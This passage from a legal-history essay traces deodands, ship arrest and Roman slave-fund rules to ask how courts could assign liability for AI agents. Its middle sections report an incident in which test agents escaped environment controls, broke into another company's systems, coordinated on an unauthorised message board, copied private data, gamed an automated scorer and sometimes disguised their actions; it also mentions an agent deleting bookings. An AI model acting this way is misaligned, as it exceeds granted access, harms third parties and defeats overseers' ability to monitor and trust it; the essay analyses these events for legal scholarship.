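
Parliament dealt with both rules in August 1846, after a campaign by the lawyer and politician Lord Campbell. One Act abolished deodands. The other, the Fatal Accidents Act, allowed the husband, wife, parents and children of a dead person to claim damages from whoever had wrongfully caused the death. A jury could award whatever the family had lost, even if it exceeded the value of the engine, which had been the limit for a deodand. But the family had to prove a wrongful act or negligence, which a deodand had not required.

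### Suing the ship

Ships that caused deaths could also be forfeited, and Holmes traces the modern action in rem, a lawsuit against a thing, to that practice. The claimant names the ship as the defendant in an admiralty court, which hears maritime cases, and an officer of the court arrests it. Anyone with an interest in the ship may defend it. If the claim succeeds, the court sells the ship and pays the claimant out of the proceeds. Some lawyers have proposed arresting AI systems in the same way.

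Holmes gives the example of a collision between two ships, the *Ticonderoga* and the *Melampus*, for which the *Ticonderoga* alone is to blame. Its owner has leased it to someone else, who chose the captain. Because the owner is not at fault and does not employ the crew, he owes nothing personally. The victim still has a lien on the *Ticonderoga*, a right to have it sold to cover the damage. If the owner of a stable hires out a horse and wagon and the customer runs someone down, the victim has no such right over the horse and wagon.

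Nineteenth-century American judges justified this by describing the ship as the offender. Chief Justice Marshall wrote that the proceeding was against the vessel "for an offence committed by the vessel". Holmes thought this description came from the same habit of blaming things that had produced the deodand. He admitted that there was also a practical reason to arrest ships, since their foreign owners might be out of reach by the time a claimant sued. That reason is enough to explain why the action survived. The historical link to the deodand is weaker, since he could not find the fifteenth-century authority that later lawyers cited for suing the ship alone.

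### The ship as the limit of liability

Under medieval maritime law, an owner whose captain did wrong could end his liability by giving the creditors the ship and its freight (the money it had earned for carrying cargo). On land, he would have been liable for all the damage his employee caused.

Congress adopted a similar rule in the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, which is still in force. An owner can limit liability to the value of the ship and its pending freight if the loss occurred without the owner's "privity or knowledge", which roughly means personal fault or awareness of what caused the loss. According to Holmes, the legislators reasoned that a merchant who puts part of his property into a risky venture should lose only that part. This reasoning justifies the limit as a way to encourage investment rather than as vengeance on the ship.

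American courts measure the ship's value after the voyage, so the fund available to victims shrinks as the damage to the ship grows. An owner whose ship sinks may have almost nothing to hand over. In 1886, the Supreme Court held that the owner's insurance money for the lost ship is not part of the fund, so the owner can keep that money while the victims are left with the value of the wreck.

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. The remaining lifeboats, fares and freight charges provided a fund of less than $100,000, while claims in the United States came to about $16 million. The Supreme Court decided in 1914 that the ship's British owner could rely on the American cap if the loss had occurred without its privity or knowledge. The claimants argued that the company had known of the dangers, and the two sides settled in 1916 for about $664,000, several times the fund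 but only about four cents for each dollar claimed.

British law based the cap on the ship's size instead of what the ship was worth after the disaster. The limit for deaths and injuries was 15 pounds a ton, which would have come to several hundred thousand pounds for the *Titanic*. Congress moved partway towards this method in 1935, after a fire on the liner *Morro Castle*. It required owners of seagoing ships to add to the fund for deaths and injuries if it fell below 60 dollars a ton, a figure that is now 420 dollars.

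The 1851 Act returned to public attention on 26 March 2024, when the container ship *Dali* hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, six construction workers died, and the wreckage blocked the port's main shipping channel. The ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to cap their liability at about $43.7 million. They valued the ship at $90 million, subtracted $28 million for repairs and $19.5 million for salvage, and added about $1.2 million in freight. Repair and salvage costs thus reduced the proposed cap by more than half. In October 2024 the companies agreed to pay the federal government about $102 million, more than twice the proposed cap, to settle its claim for the cost of responding to the disaster.

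By the summer of 2026, parties had also settled or dropped most of the original 54 civil claims, and neither company admitted wrongdoing in the settlements (Simpson, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*). In July, the city, the county and a group of businesses were still opposing the companies' efforts to limit liability (WCBM, 2026, *Baltimore, business owners fight Dali owners’ bid to limit liability*). On 25 August, Judge James Bredar dismissed most of what the city, county and businesses were asking for.

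Bredar relied on a 1927 Supreme Court decision, *Robins Dry Dock*, not on the value of the ship. Under *Robins*, someone who suffers a purely financial loss because a ship damaged another person's property cannot recover it from the shipowner. Dockworkers, exporters and a sugar business lost income when the bridge fell, but none of them owned the bridge, so their claims would have failed even without the 1851 Act. Simpson lists the claims that Bredar allowed to continue: the city's over a water main under the river, four over damaged cargo, and the county's if it can prove a property interest in damaged waterways and shorelines.

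Grace Ocean and Synergy have also sued the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, alleging that it designed and built a defective ship. Hyundai won a ruling on 3 August that the case belonged in another court, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere*. Grace Ocean and Synergy have since argued before a federal appeals court that the judge was wrong to dismiss the case, as Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told* reports.

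## What surrendering an AI agent would mean

Roman surrender required a single wrongdoer with a market price, whom the owner could produce and would lose by surrendering. An AI agent is software, which its owner can copy, replace or delete in seconds. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the platform for open-source AI, is a hard test of whether anyone could surrender an AI agent.

### The Hugging Face break-in

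Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. It did not know whose AI was responsible.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on test problems got around the controls on their environment and searched other companies' systems for solutions, though no one had told them to. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face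 systems, companies say*.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that worked together on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

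Before OpenAI could surrender the wrongdoer to Hugging Face, someone would have to decide what the wrongdoer was.

### Instance, agent or weights

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent from the model underneath it. The agent consists of its interaction history, its data, its tools and the code that connects them. The model consists of weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training and that determine its responses. One set of weights can run thousands of agents at once. Each run is called an instance, and it ends when the task ends or someone stops it.

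The Roman formula min(D, V) used one value, V, for what the owner lost and what the victim gained, because a single slave passed from one to the other. With software, the two amounts can differ widely. Let R be the owner's cost of replacing what is surrendered, and let S be what the victim can earn by using or selling it. The owner loses the smaller of D and R, and a victim who accepts surrender receives S.

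For a running instance, R and S are both close to zero. The owner can start another for the price of some computing time, and the victim gets a process that is about to end. Usually the instance would already have ended before the owner could surrender it. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, four days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. In Rome, a claim lapsed if the slave died before the parties joined issue. The same rule for instances would free the owner from nearly every claim.

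A configured agent is worth more because it includes records of earlier work and settings that someone has spent time refining. But the owner can deliver the files and keep a copy, so R stays near zero unless a court orders the owner to delete every copy and can verify the deletion. The victim also gets less than the owner had. A sensible owner would cancel the agent's passwords and payment details first, and the files may not work the same way on another model. Leibo and colleagues point to people whose AI companions sometimes responded very differently to the same chat history after moving to a new model.

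The weights of a leading model are so expensive to produce that R is enormous, and a developer would pay almost any ordinary claim rather than surrender the weights. For those claims, D is smaller than R, so the cap never takes effect and the developer is liable in full.

Handing over weights could also be dangerous. An unreleased research prototype carried out most of the intrusion, and OpenAI responded by deactivating and encrypting it and restricting its own researchers' access. Surrender would have meant sending Hugging Face a model that had just broken into parts of two companies' networks.

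The owner's liability therefore ranges from almost nothing to the full loss, depending on which software the law treats as the wrongdoer. The evidence from the incident does not favour one answer. In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product, which suggests the fault lay in the configuration. But unauthorised communication between agents had become more common over a training run that contributed to the prototype, so the weights were part of the cause too.

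### Deployers that rent the model

A deployer often doesn't have the model's weights to surrender. If a car rental firm had demanded the surrender of the agent that deleted its bookings, PocketOS, the deployer, could have offered its instructions and logs, and Anysphere could have offered its tool, Cursor. Only Anthropic, which developed the model, could have handed over the weights.

Roman law excused people who had borrowed a slave and owners who could not produce the slave. Applied literally to PocketOS, these rules would make Anthropic the defendant and excuse the deployer, which chose the agent's task and left an access token within its reach. Anthropic would then pay the whole claim rather than surrender its model, which is worth far more than a weekend of lost bookings.

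Lawmakers could instead let the deployer surrender its rented access. But a subscription that costs 50 dollars a month is worth about 50 dollars, and the deployer could buy another the same day. That cap would be even lower than the 300 dollars such a customer can recover under Anysphere's standard terms.

### Claims that follow a copy

In Roman law, a claim for harm done by a slave followed the slave to each new owner. Suppose a deployer's agent does damage in March, the deployer moves the agent's history and tools to another company's model in April, and the victim sues in May. If the claim follows the configured agent, it now concerns an agent whose behaviour may have changed with the model. If it follows the weights, the victim has to sue the original model's developer, whose model thousands of other customers still use.

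Developers also alter weights through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes some of them, and merging, which combines two models into one, for instance by averaging their weights. If liability passed to every model derived from the original, a thousand fine-tuned versions could each carry a claim for the same accident, and a merged model would carry the claims against both models it came from. If any change to the weights ended the claim, an owner could escape the claim with an hour of extra training. A rule between these extremes would need a threshold of similarity, and it is hard to see where a court would set it.

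Open release makes the problem worse. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A claim that followed the weights would make every user a possible defendant. Surrender would also give the victim nothing of value, because S is zero for a free file. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines, and thought at the time that the attackers might also be using an open-weight model. If they had been, surrendering the weights would have given Hugging Face something it could already download.

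Leibo and colleagues worry that an agent under sanction could evade it by cloning itself and obtaining new credentials, much as the owners of a failed business set up a "phoenix company" and leave the debts behind. They discuss permanent identifiers, records of which agent created which, and a probationary status for new agents from operators that have already incurred sanctions. These measures could work for agents that need registration to do business, but they would not stop someone from running an unregistered copy on private hardware.

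### Which agents to hand over

All the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so the victim had only one company to pursue once OpenAI came forward. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) separates "thin" identification, which connects an AI's actions to a human or company, from "thick" identification, which tells AI agents apart as stable units with coherent goals. Surrender requires both, because the victim needs an owner to sue and the owner needs to know what to deliver.

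Thick identification would have been very difficult in this test, which involved tens of thousands of agents running on several models. One agent set up the message board, and its "designated successor", as METR calls it, organised hundreds of others. While the successor was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents that accepted them often passed work on, and 9 of the 30 runs METR sampled had received tasks that came directly or indirectly from the successor.

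Roman law could deal with a chain of command, such as a slave captain and the under-slave who served as his sailor, but these agents had no fixed ranks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private data, although the research prototype was responsible for most of the intrusion. Other agents found the board and declined to join, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. If OpenAI had surrendered all 1,200 agents, it would have handed over some that had obstructed the attack.

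The records were also unreliable. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, worked with about 1,300 transcripts and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised what it did, though only on a small scale.

This counting would not have increased what Hugging Face received, since 700 finished instances are worth no more than one, but it matters for deterrence. Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty on the wrong AI does nothing to discourage the one that caused the harm. They imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents to improve a Wi-Fi connection. The agents end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some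 of the agents no longer exist and nobody admits to running another of them.

In that case even the owner is unknown. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, explain that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified person or company. A victim could then find out whom to sue, whether or not the law allows surrender.

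### Seizing funds and arresting software

Modern courts do not have to hand the agent over to the victim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software, borrowing from the admiralty action in rem. They are mainly concerned with agents that have no identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

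Seizing funds compensates the victim up to the amount in the account. It also deters the owner, if the owner cannot empty the account first. Arbel and colleagues think it could deter an agent as well, because an agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals. Their argument requires only that the agent can foresee the penalty and adjust its plans, not that it is conscious. The agents at Hugging Face did adjust their plans to avoid disqualification by an automated scorer, which gives the idea some support. However, those agents acted on a mistaken belief about how the scorer worked, and an agent that misunderstands a legal penalty may respond just as badly.

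The owner of an arrested ship loses money every day it stays in port, and so has a reason to appear in court and provide security for the claim. Arresting an AI agent gives a court the same leverage only if the owner cannot replace the agent. An owner who can start an identical agent elsewhere loses almost nothing. The arrest may still help the victim by preserving the agent's logs and memory as evidence.

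Leibo and colleagues describe another asset that a court could seize, the agent's registered title to do business. If agents could not trade without one, losing it would hurt even an owner that had kept copies of the software. But the permanent identifiers they discuss are not transferable, so that no one can buy a clean record. A court could therefore cancel such a title but not sell it to pay the victim.

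### Deleting a model

American regulators have already made companies destroy models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and algorithms but paid no fine. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

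These orders took away what the companies had gained by breaking the law, but they did not compensate anyone, because a deleted model cannot be sold. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the doorbell camera company Ring required the company to delete models derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed and, separately, to pay 5.8 million dollars for customer refunds.

Deletion can deter a company strongly if the model was expensive to train. It also prevents further use of that model, unless copies have already left the company. But the FTC's cases concerned how companies obtained their training data, whereas the complaint against an agent is about what it did. A frontier model might cause one modest loss while doing useful work for millions of people. Deleting it would cause a far greater loss to the developer and those users, and the victim would still receive nothing. If AI systems turn out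 to have interests, there may also be a moral objection to deleting them.

### Shutting an agent down

A court might order an agent to stop. Lemley and Casey (2019) point out in *Remedies for Robots* that courts usually enforce such orders by threatening punishment for contempt, which does not deter a machine. An order against a robot is in effect an order for someone to change its code. The owner may lack both the technical skill and the legal right to do that, so the court may only be able to order the owner to request a change from the supplier or take the robot out of service.

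Shutting down an AI agent prevents that agent from repeating the harm. It deters the owner to the extent that the owner loses income, but it does not compensate the victim. OpenAI shut down its prototype without a court order by isolating it. This could not prevent similar attacks by other models, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

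On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the company's safety practices. He is seeking court orders to end the alleged misconduct, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any resulting profits, and a penalty of 2,500 dollars for each violation by each defendant (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

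These demands are all against the company rather than its agents, but the penalty could raise the counting problem again. It would be 2,500 dollars per defendant if a court treated the attack as one violation, or 1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 agents separately. Hugging Face would not receive the penalty and would need its own claim to recover the cost of the clean-up.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would provide a different way to shut down agents that shop or manage accounts for consumers. Providers would have to register with the FTC, which could remove those that broke the rules, and online platforms could revoke a malicious agent's access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

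### What the purchasing agent's victims would get

The firm in the invented case could sell its purchasing agent for 5,000 euros, and the stranger suffered 200,000 euros in damage. Suppose that rebuilding the agent from scratch would also cost 5,000 euros, and that the developer's weights are worth 100 million. The table shows the result of each remedy if the stranger were the only claimant.

| Remedy | Loss to the firm or developer (euros) | Most the stranger receives (euros) |
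|---|---|---|
| Firm surrenders the running instance | About 0 | 0 |
| Firm surrenders the configured agent but keeps a copy | About 0 | 5,000 |
| Firm surrenders the configured agent and deletes all copies | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Developer must surrender the weights or pay | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Court orders the firm to delete the agent | 5,000 | 0 |
| Court seizes the agent's fund | 10,000 | 10,000 |

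The agent would probably sell for less than 5,000 euros, because few buyers would pay full price for one that had just caused 200,000 euros of damage, especially if the seller might have kept a copy. The stranger could use the agent instead of selling it, but would need a subscription to the developer's model and a reason to buy stock.

Arrest would not put much pressure on the firm either. If the agent saves it 200 euros a day and a replacement takes ten days and 5,000 euros to build, losing the agent would cost the firm 7,000 euros, and it would not pay 200,000 to avoid that.

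The supplier, who is owed 30,000 euros, has no more use for the agent than the stranger does. Of the assets the firm itself could lose, only the 10,000 euros in the fund is sure to be of value to either of them, and the firm decides how much to keep there.

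## The slave's fund and the master's liability in Roman law

A Roman master, like the firm in the invented case, decided how much to leave in the peculium, a fund that he owned and his slave managed. If the slave bought goods or borrowed money and did not pay, the creditor could sue the master, who usually owed no more than the fund was worth. But a master who had ordered the deal, or had put the slave in charge of a shop or a ship, owed the whole debt.

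The creditor had to sue the master because a slave could not owe anything in civil law, as Ulpian notes at Digest 15.1.41. A son under his father's power could, so his creditor had a claim against the son for the full amount and against the father up to the value of the fund.

### What the fund contained

According to Ulpian, peculium meant a small sum of money or a little property (15.1.5 in Scott's translation), but a slave's fund could also include land, trading stock, debts owed by customers, and other slaves. The law counted these people as assets, so the fund lost value if one of them died.

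Business records from Puteoli, a port near Naples, show slaves making substantial deals. Pelloso (2018), in *Serviles personae in Roman Law*, describes a slave named Hesicus who lent a grain dealer 10,000 sesterces on behalf of his absent master. A few days later Hesicus lent him another 3,000 and took Alexandrian wheat as security. He then rented the warehouse space where the wheat was stored from Diognetus, a slave who was probably trading with a peculium. Schermaier writes that the vast majority of slaves instead worked on large estates, in mines and quarries or on galleys, but that most of the surviving evidence concerns a better-off minority.

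Whether a slave had a fund, and what was in it, depended on what the master had done. Paulus explains at 15.1.8 that a master who wanted to add property had to hand it over, or treat it as handed over if the slave already held it. Recording in the accounts that he owed the slave money was not enough. He could remove property just by changing his mind. Ulpian thought a slave could have a fund simply because the master had not taken it away, but the slave needed explicit permission to manage it freely.

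To value the fund, a judge subtracted whatever the slave owed to the master and to others in the master's power. Ulpian explains at 15.1.9 that the law presumed the master had already collected from his own slave, ahead of the other creditors. The master therefore always came first, however late he had lent the money. If the slave had stolen from the master, the master could deduct the loss but not the extra penalty that a thief normally owed. If the slave had wounded himself, the master could not deduct anything for the injury itself, but he could deduct the cost of treating it.

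The fund did not include the slave's own value, since no one could be part of his own peculium (Africanus, 15.1.38). Roman creditors therefore had less to claim against than creditors under the Hanafi rule, who could have a trading slave sold to pay his debts.

### When the master owed everything

Three of the six actions against a master had no cap. The first, *quod iussu*, applied when he had ordered the transaction. Ulpian reasons at 15.4.1 that a creditor who relied on such an order had in a sense contracted with the master. The order could be a letter or message about one deal, or a general statement that people could do any business they liked with the slave Stichus at the master's risk. The master could withdraw the order before a debt arose. If he approved a deal afterwards, he was liable in the same way. Pelloso thinks Diognetus's master confirmed the warehouse lease by an order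 of this kind.

The *actio exercitoria* covered contracts made by a ship's captain, who could be a slave or a free man. The defendant was whoever received the ship's earnings, whether owner or lessee. Ulpian explains at 14.1.1, in Scott's translation, that people who deal with a captain often lack the time or opportunity to find out who he is, whereas they can make inquiries about a shopkeeper. Out of the same concern for customers, he says that if the captain appointed a substitute, the substitute's contracts also bound the shipowner, even if the shipowner had forbidden the captain to use that particular man.

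The shipowner was liable only for contracts within the captain's job. A captain appointed to carry vegetables or hemp did not bind him by agreeing to carry marble. Africanus writes at 14.1.7 that someone who lent money for repairs had to know that the ship needed them, but did not have to prove that the captain had spent the money on the ship. The lender also had to avoid lending much more than the repairs required, or lending money for a sail on an island where nobody sold sails.

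The *actio institoria* applied the same principle to someone appointed to run a shop or another business. Ulpian reasoned that a person who profits from a manager's acts should also be bound by the manager's contracts. The manager could be a man or a woman, slave or free, and even a child. A manager appointed to buy could bind the master through purchases but not sales.

A master could limit this liability by posting a notice telling people not to deal with the manager, but the jurists set strict conditions. The notice had to hang in front of the shop in plain letters, in Greek or Latin depending on the place. If rain destroyed it, the master was liable again. He was also liable if the manager took it down to deceive a customer, unless the customer was part of the fraud. A master who kept changing who could deal with the manager was liable to all the customers.

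Even a valid notice did not protect a master from claims on the fund he had given his slave. Paulus considers a sign forbidding business with the slave Januarius and concludes at 15.1.47 that it removed only the unlimited claim.

### A claim on the fund

When the master had neither ordered the deal nor appointed the slave to make it, the creditor could still sue him under the *actio de peculio*. The judge limited the award to the value of the fund at the time of judgment, so a creditor could sue while the fund was empty and still recover if it held money by the end of the case. If the fund later grew, he could sue again for the rest of what he was owed.

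The first creditor to obtain judgment had the better position, as with noxal claims (Gaius, 15.1.10), so the creditors did not share the fund in proportion to what they were owed. A few claims, such as a ward's claim against a slave who had acted as his guardian, ranked ahead of ordinary debts, but not ahead of the master's own claim.

A master could defeat this system by emptying the fund, so the praetor dealt with the obvious cases. Under 15.1.21, the judge added back anything the master had removed in bad faith, for example because he expected a lawsuit. The judge also added back losses that the master had fraudulently let the slave cause to the creditors. If the master withdrew money honestly, before any sign of trouble, the creditors could claim only against what remained in the fund.

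Creditors also had only one year after the slave died, became free or changed hands to claim on the fund in the former master's possession. If the master had sold the slave, they could also sue the buyer, who was liable up to the value of the fund the slave had while the buyer owned him.

### When the master knew about the trade

A master who knew that the slave was trading with the fund lost his right to be paid first. He had to share the trading assets with the other creditors in proportion to their claims, and the *actio tributoria* enforced this distribution. Ulpian explains at 14.4.1 that the rule applied if the master knew of the business and did not object, even if he did not want it to exist.

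Suppose the fund holds 1,000 sesterces, all of it trading stock. The slave owes 300 to the master, 600 to creditor A and 500 to creditor B. Under the ordinary claim on the fund, the master deducts his 300, which leaves 700. If A wins judgment first, A takes 600 and B gets the last 100. B still gets only 100 if the master pays A with his own money, because Ulpian lets the master also deduct that payment when B sues. Under the shared distribution, the master, A and B each receive about 71 per cent of what the slave owes them.

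| Basis of the claim | A receives | B receives | Left to the master from the fund | Master pays from other property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, shop manager or shipmaster | 600 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Shared distribution | 429 | 357 | 214 | 0 |
| Claim on the fund, A first | 600 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Claim on the fund, B first | 200 | 500 | 300 | 0 |

Knowing about the trade costs the master 86 sesterces. An owner who knew of his slave's wrong and could have stopped it lost the cap on liability that noxal surrender gave him. In a contract claim, a master who knew of the trade lost only his priority over the slave's other creditors.

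Each creditor had to choose between the two actions for any one debt. A does better with the claim on the fund if he expects to win judgment first, and B does better with the distribution if he expects to come second. The choice also depended on how much of the fund was in the business, since the distribution covered only trading stock, its proceeds and the equipment of the trade. If only 500 of the 1,000 sesterces were trading assets, the distribution would give A about 214 and B about 179, while the claim on the whole fund would still leave 700 for the two of them.

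The master distributed the stock himself, and creditors could sue if he dishonestly gave them too little. In Julian's example at 14.4.12, the stock is worth 30 gold coins, the master has lent the slave 15, and two other creditors have lent 30 between them. The master keeps 15 and gives them 15, but he should have kept only 10, so he owes them another 5. A master who did not want the task could hand over the stock and let an arbiter divide it.

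If a slave ran two businesses, such as making cloaks and weaving linen, Ulpian treated the creditors of each business separately. He did the same for two shops in one trade, one of them across the Tiber, because otherwise one shop's creditors would be paid out of the other's stock.

Under the law on slaves who operated ships, the master's liability rose with his involvement. If he had consented to the venture, he was liable in full. If he knew of it but had not consented, he had to share the assets with the creditors. If he knew nothing, creditors could claim only against the slave's fund (Paulus, 14.1.6).

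### What the master had gained

Under the *actio de in rem verso*, a creditor could recover from the master whatever the slave had spent for the master's benefit. In the *Fourth Commentary* of his textbook, Gaius imagines a slave who borrows ten sesterces, pays five to one of his master's creditors and spends the other five on something else. The master owes the first five even if the fund is empty, but owes the other five only up to the amount in the fund. Buckland therefore treats this claim and the claim on the fund as a single action, in which the creditor turned to the fund for whatever the master's gain did not cover.

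A and B would get nothing from this part of the action, because none of the money went to the master. This part mattered most when the fund was empty or the one-year limit had passed, since it had no time limit of its own.

The jurists had to decide what counted as a benefit. Repairing the master's house counted, and so did buying grain for his household, even if the grain then burned in his granary. Decorating the house with stucco did not count unless the master had agreed to it. Ulpian, at 15.3.3, let the creditor remove the decoration if this did not damage the house.

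Alfenus describes a slave who rented a farm from his master and received oxen to work it. The oxen were unsuitable, so the master ordered the slave to sell them and buy others. The slave did so, but he never paid for the new oxen and then ran out of money. The seller sued the master, who had the new oxen. Alfenus answered that the master owed only the difference between the value of the new oxen and the sale price of the old ones. If the old pair had sold for 800 sesterces and the new pair was worth 1,000, the seller would have recovered 200 on this ground.

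### The order in which the actions appeared

Historians disagree about which of the six actions the praetors created first. Heine and Quintavalla describe a gradual process that left several remedies in force at the same time.

Each action must have existed by the time of the earliest jurist whom the Digest quotes on it. Servius, who died in 43 BC, discussed liability for managers and deductions from the fund. His pupils Ofilius and Alfenus dealt with ships' captains and with the master's gains. The earliest jurist quoted on shared distributions and on the master's orders is Labeo, who died around AD 10. These last two actions may be as old as the others, because Justinian's compilers kept only a small part of the earlier jurists' writings.

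Ulpian defends the claim against shipowners by comparing it with the claim over shop managers. This is weak evidence that the shop rule was older, because he was writing more than two centuries after Servius and may simply have found the comparison useful.

### Was this an early limited company?

A modern company separates business property from its owners' personal property in two ways. Limited liability prevents the business's creditors from claiming the owners' other property. Entity shielding prevents the owners' personal creditors from claiming business property until the business's own creditors have been paid.

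Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti, in *Early elements of the corporate form* (2009), argue that a business run by a slave had both protections. They also argue that, like a company, it could continue over time and its manager could bind it directly. The published version, *Depersonalization of Business in Ancient Rome*, calls the arrangement a "functional equivalent of the modern corporate form". They note the paradox that masters acquired limited liability through a rule that increased what they owed, since earlier law had not made masters answer for their slaves' deals at all.

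Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2014), in *Incomplete Organizations*, argue that the business lacked entity shielding because its creditors had no first claim on its assets. Suppose the master in the example also owes 2,000 sesterces to a moneylender who has nothing to do with the slave's trade. If the trade were a modern company, A and B would be paid from its 1,000 before the moneylender got anything. Hansmann and colleagues hold that Roman law gave A and B no such priority.

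The Digest supports them. The master ranked ahead of A and B unless he knew about the trade, and he could take money out of the fund whenever he liked, as long as he acted honestly. If the master had such free access to the fund, it is hard to see what would have stopped his personal creditors from reaching it. Ulpian's rule about two shops is the closest thing to entity shielding in these extracts, but it protected the creditors of one shop from those of the other, not from the master's personal creditors.

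The master's limited liability was also narrower than a modern shareholder's. A shareholder can vote to appoint a director and still lose no more than the investment, but a Roman who appointed a manager owed all the debts the manager incurred in the job. The cap therefore protected only a master who stayed out of the slave's business.

Several investors could own a slave jointly and trade through his fund. In an abstract on Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Roman Business Associations* (2014), Andreas Fleckner argues that none of the Roman forms of joint business led to large firms with publicly traded shares. One reason was that Roman law made it hard to commit capital for long. Hansmann and colleagues add that aristocrats looked down on commerce, that emperors distrusted strong organisations outside the state, and that wealthy families could already finance most businesses themselves.

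### Contracts and wrongs

The fund limited claims on contracts, and victims of a slave's theft or violence had to use the noxal action instead. At Digest 14.1.1, Ulpian distinguishes claims on a contract from claims for an offence. Someone who appoints a captain invites people to contract with him, but does not invite them to accept being robbed. Gaius also separates the two kinds of claim, finishing with the contract actions before he turns to wrongs. At Digest 50.17.58, Ulpian gives the general rule that penal claims do not usually give rise to an action on the peculium against a father.

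There were exceptions. If a slave stole something and the master profited, Ulpian allowed a claim on the fund up to the amount of the profit. If a court had given judgment against a son, the father owed the judgment debt up to the value of the fund, even where the original claim could not have been brought against the fund.

Some businesses carried heavier liability for wrongs. A shipowner was not bound by contracts made with his sailors, but he was liable for offences by anyone working on board, because he was supposed to make sure his crew were careful and honest. Labeo discussed an undertaker whose slave robbed a corpse while preparing it for burial, and allowed a claim modelled on the one for managers, in addition to the claims for theft and insult.

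The slave's wrongs could also reduce what his contract creditors received. Under 15.1.11, a master who paid damages in a noxal action could deduct the payment from the fund, but he could deduct nothing if he surrendered the slave. If the slave in the example had broken a merchant's jars and the master had paid 400 in damages, only 300 would have remained for A and B instead of 700. A and B would have borne the cost of compensating the merchant, even though he had no claim on the fund.

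Under these rules, the supplier in the hypothetical case could demand the full 30,000 euros, because the firm deployed the purchasing agent to buy stock, which is what a Roman master appointed a manager to do. The claim would be limited to the fund of 10,000 euros only if the firm had given the agent money to trade with and no particular job.

The stranger would have no claim on the fund, only a noxal claim, which the firm could settle by surrendering the agent. Modern proposals to pay accident victims from an AI agent's fund therefore extend the peculium's limit to people who never chose to deal with the agent, which Roman law did not generally do.

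## A ring-fenced fund for AI agents

A digital peculium is money that an owner sets aside to pay claims that result from an AI agent's actions. In most versions, the owner owes nothing beyond that money. The name comes from the Roman slave's fund, which capped contract claims, but some modern versions would cap accident claims too.

### Who has proposed it

Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, sketched an early version of this idea in SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008). He had in mind software that trades shares or bids in auctions. In a closed market, members can sign a framework agreement that settles who owes what when an agent's deal goes wrong. Katz thought this excluded too many traders, and wanted agents to be able to deal with anyone.

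Registration is optional in Katz's scheme, but owners who do not register an agent are strictly liable for whatever it does. Those who register it and provide a fund, backed by a financial institution such as an insurer, get limited liability. An online register shows who owns the agent, how large the fund is and how much of it is committed to earlier contracts. The parties to each new contract agree on a maximum exposure, which the register deducts from the available balance. He would probably lift the cap for fraud, and for dangerous goods that kill or injure someone.

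The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo took up the comparison with Roman slaves in 2011, and his 2013 book *The Laws of Robots* considers a digital peculium for AI. *Digital Specific Property of Robots* (Izumo, 2018) compares the idea with possible rules for a driverless taxi. One advantage Izumo finds is that a robot can have a fund without being a legal person. Another is that lawmakers can reuse the Roman rules that protected masters and creditors without upsetting existing law. Izumo calls the fund a "chrysalis" institution, suited to supervising robots until they become truly autonomous.

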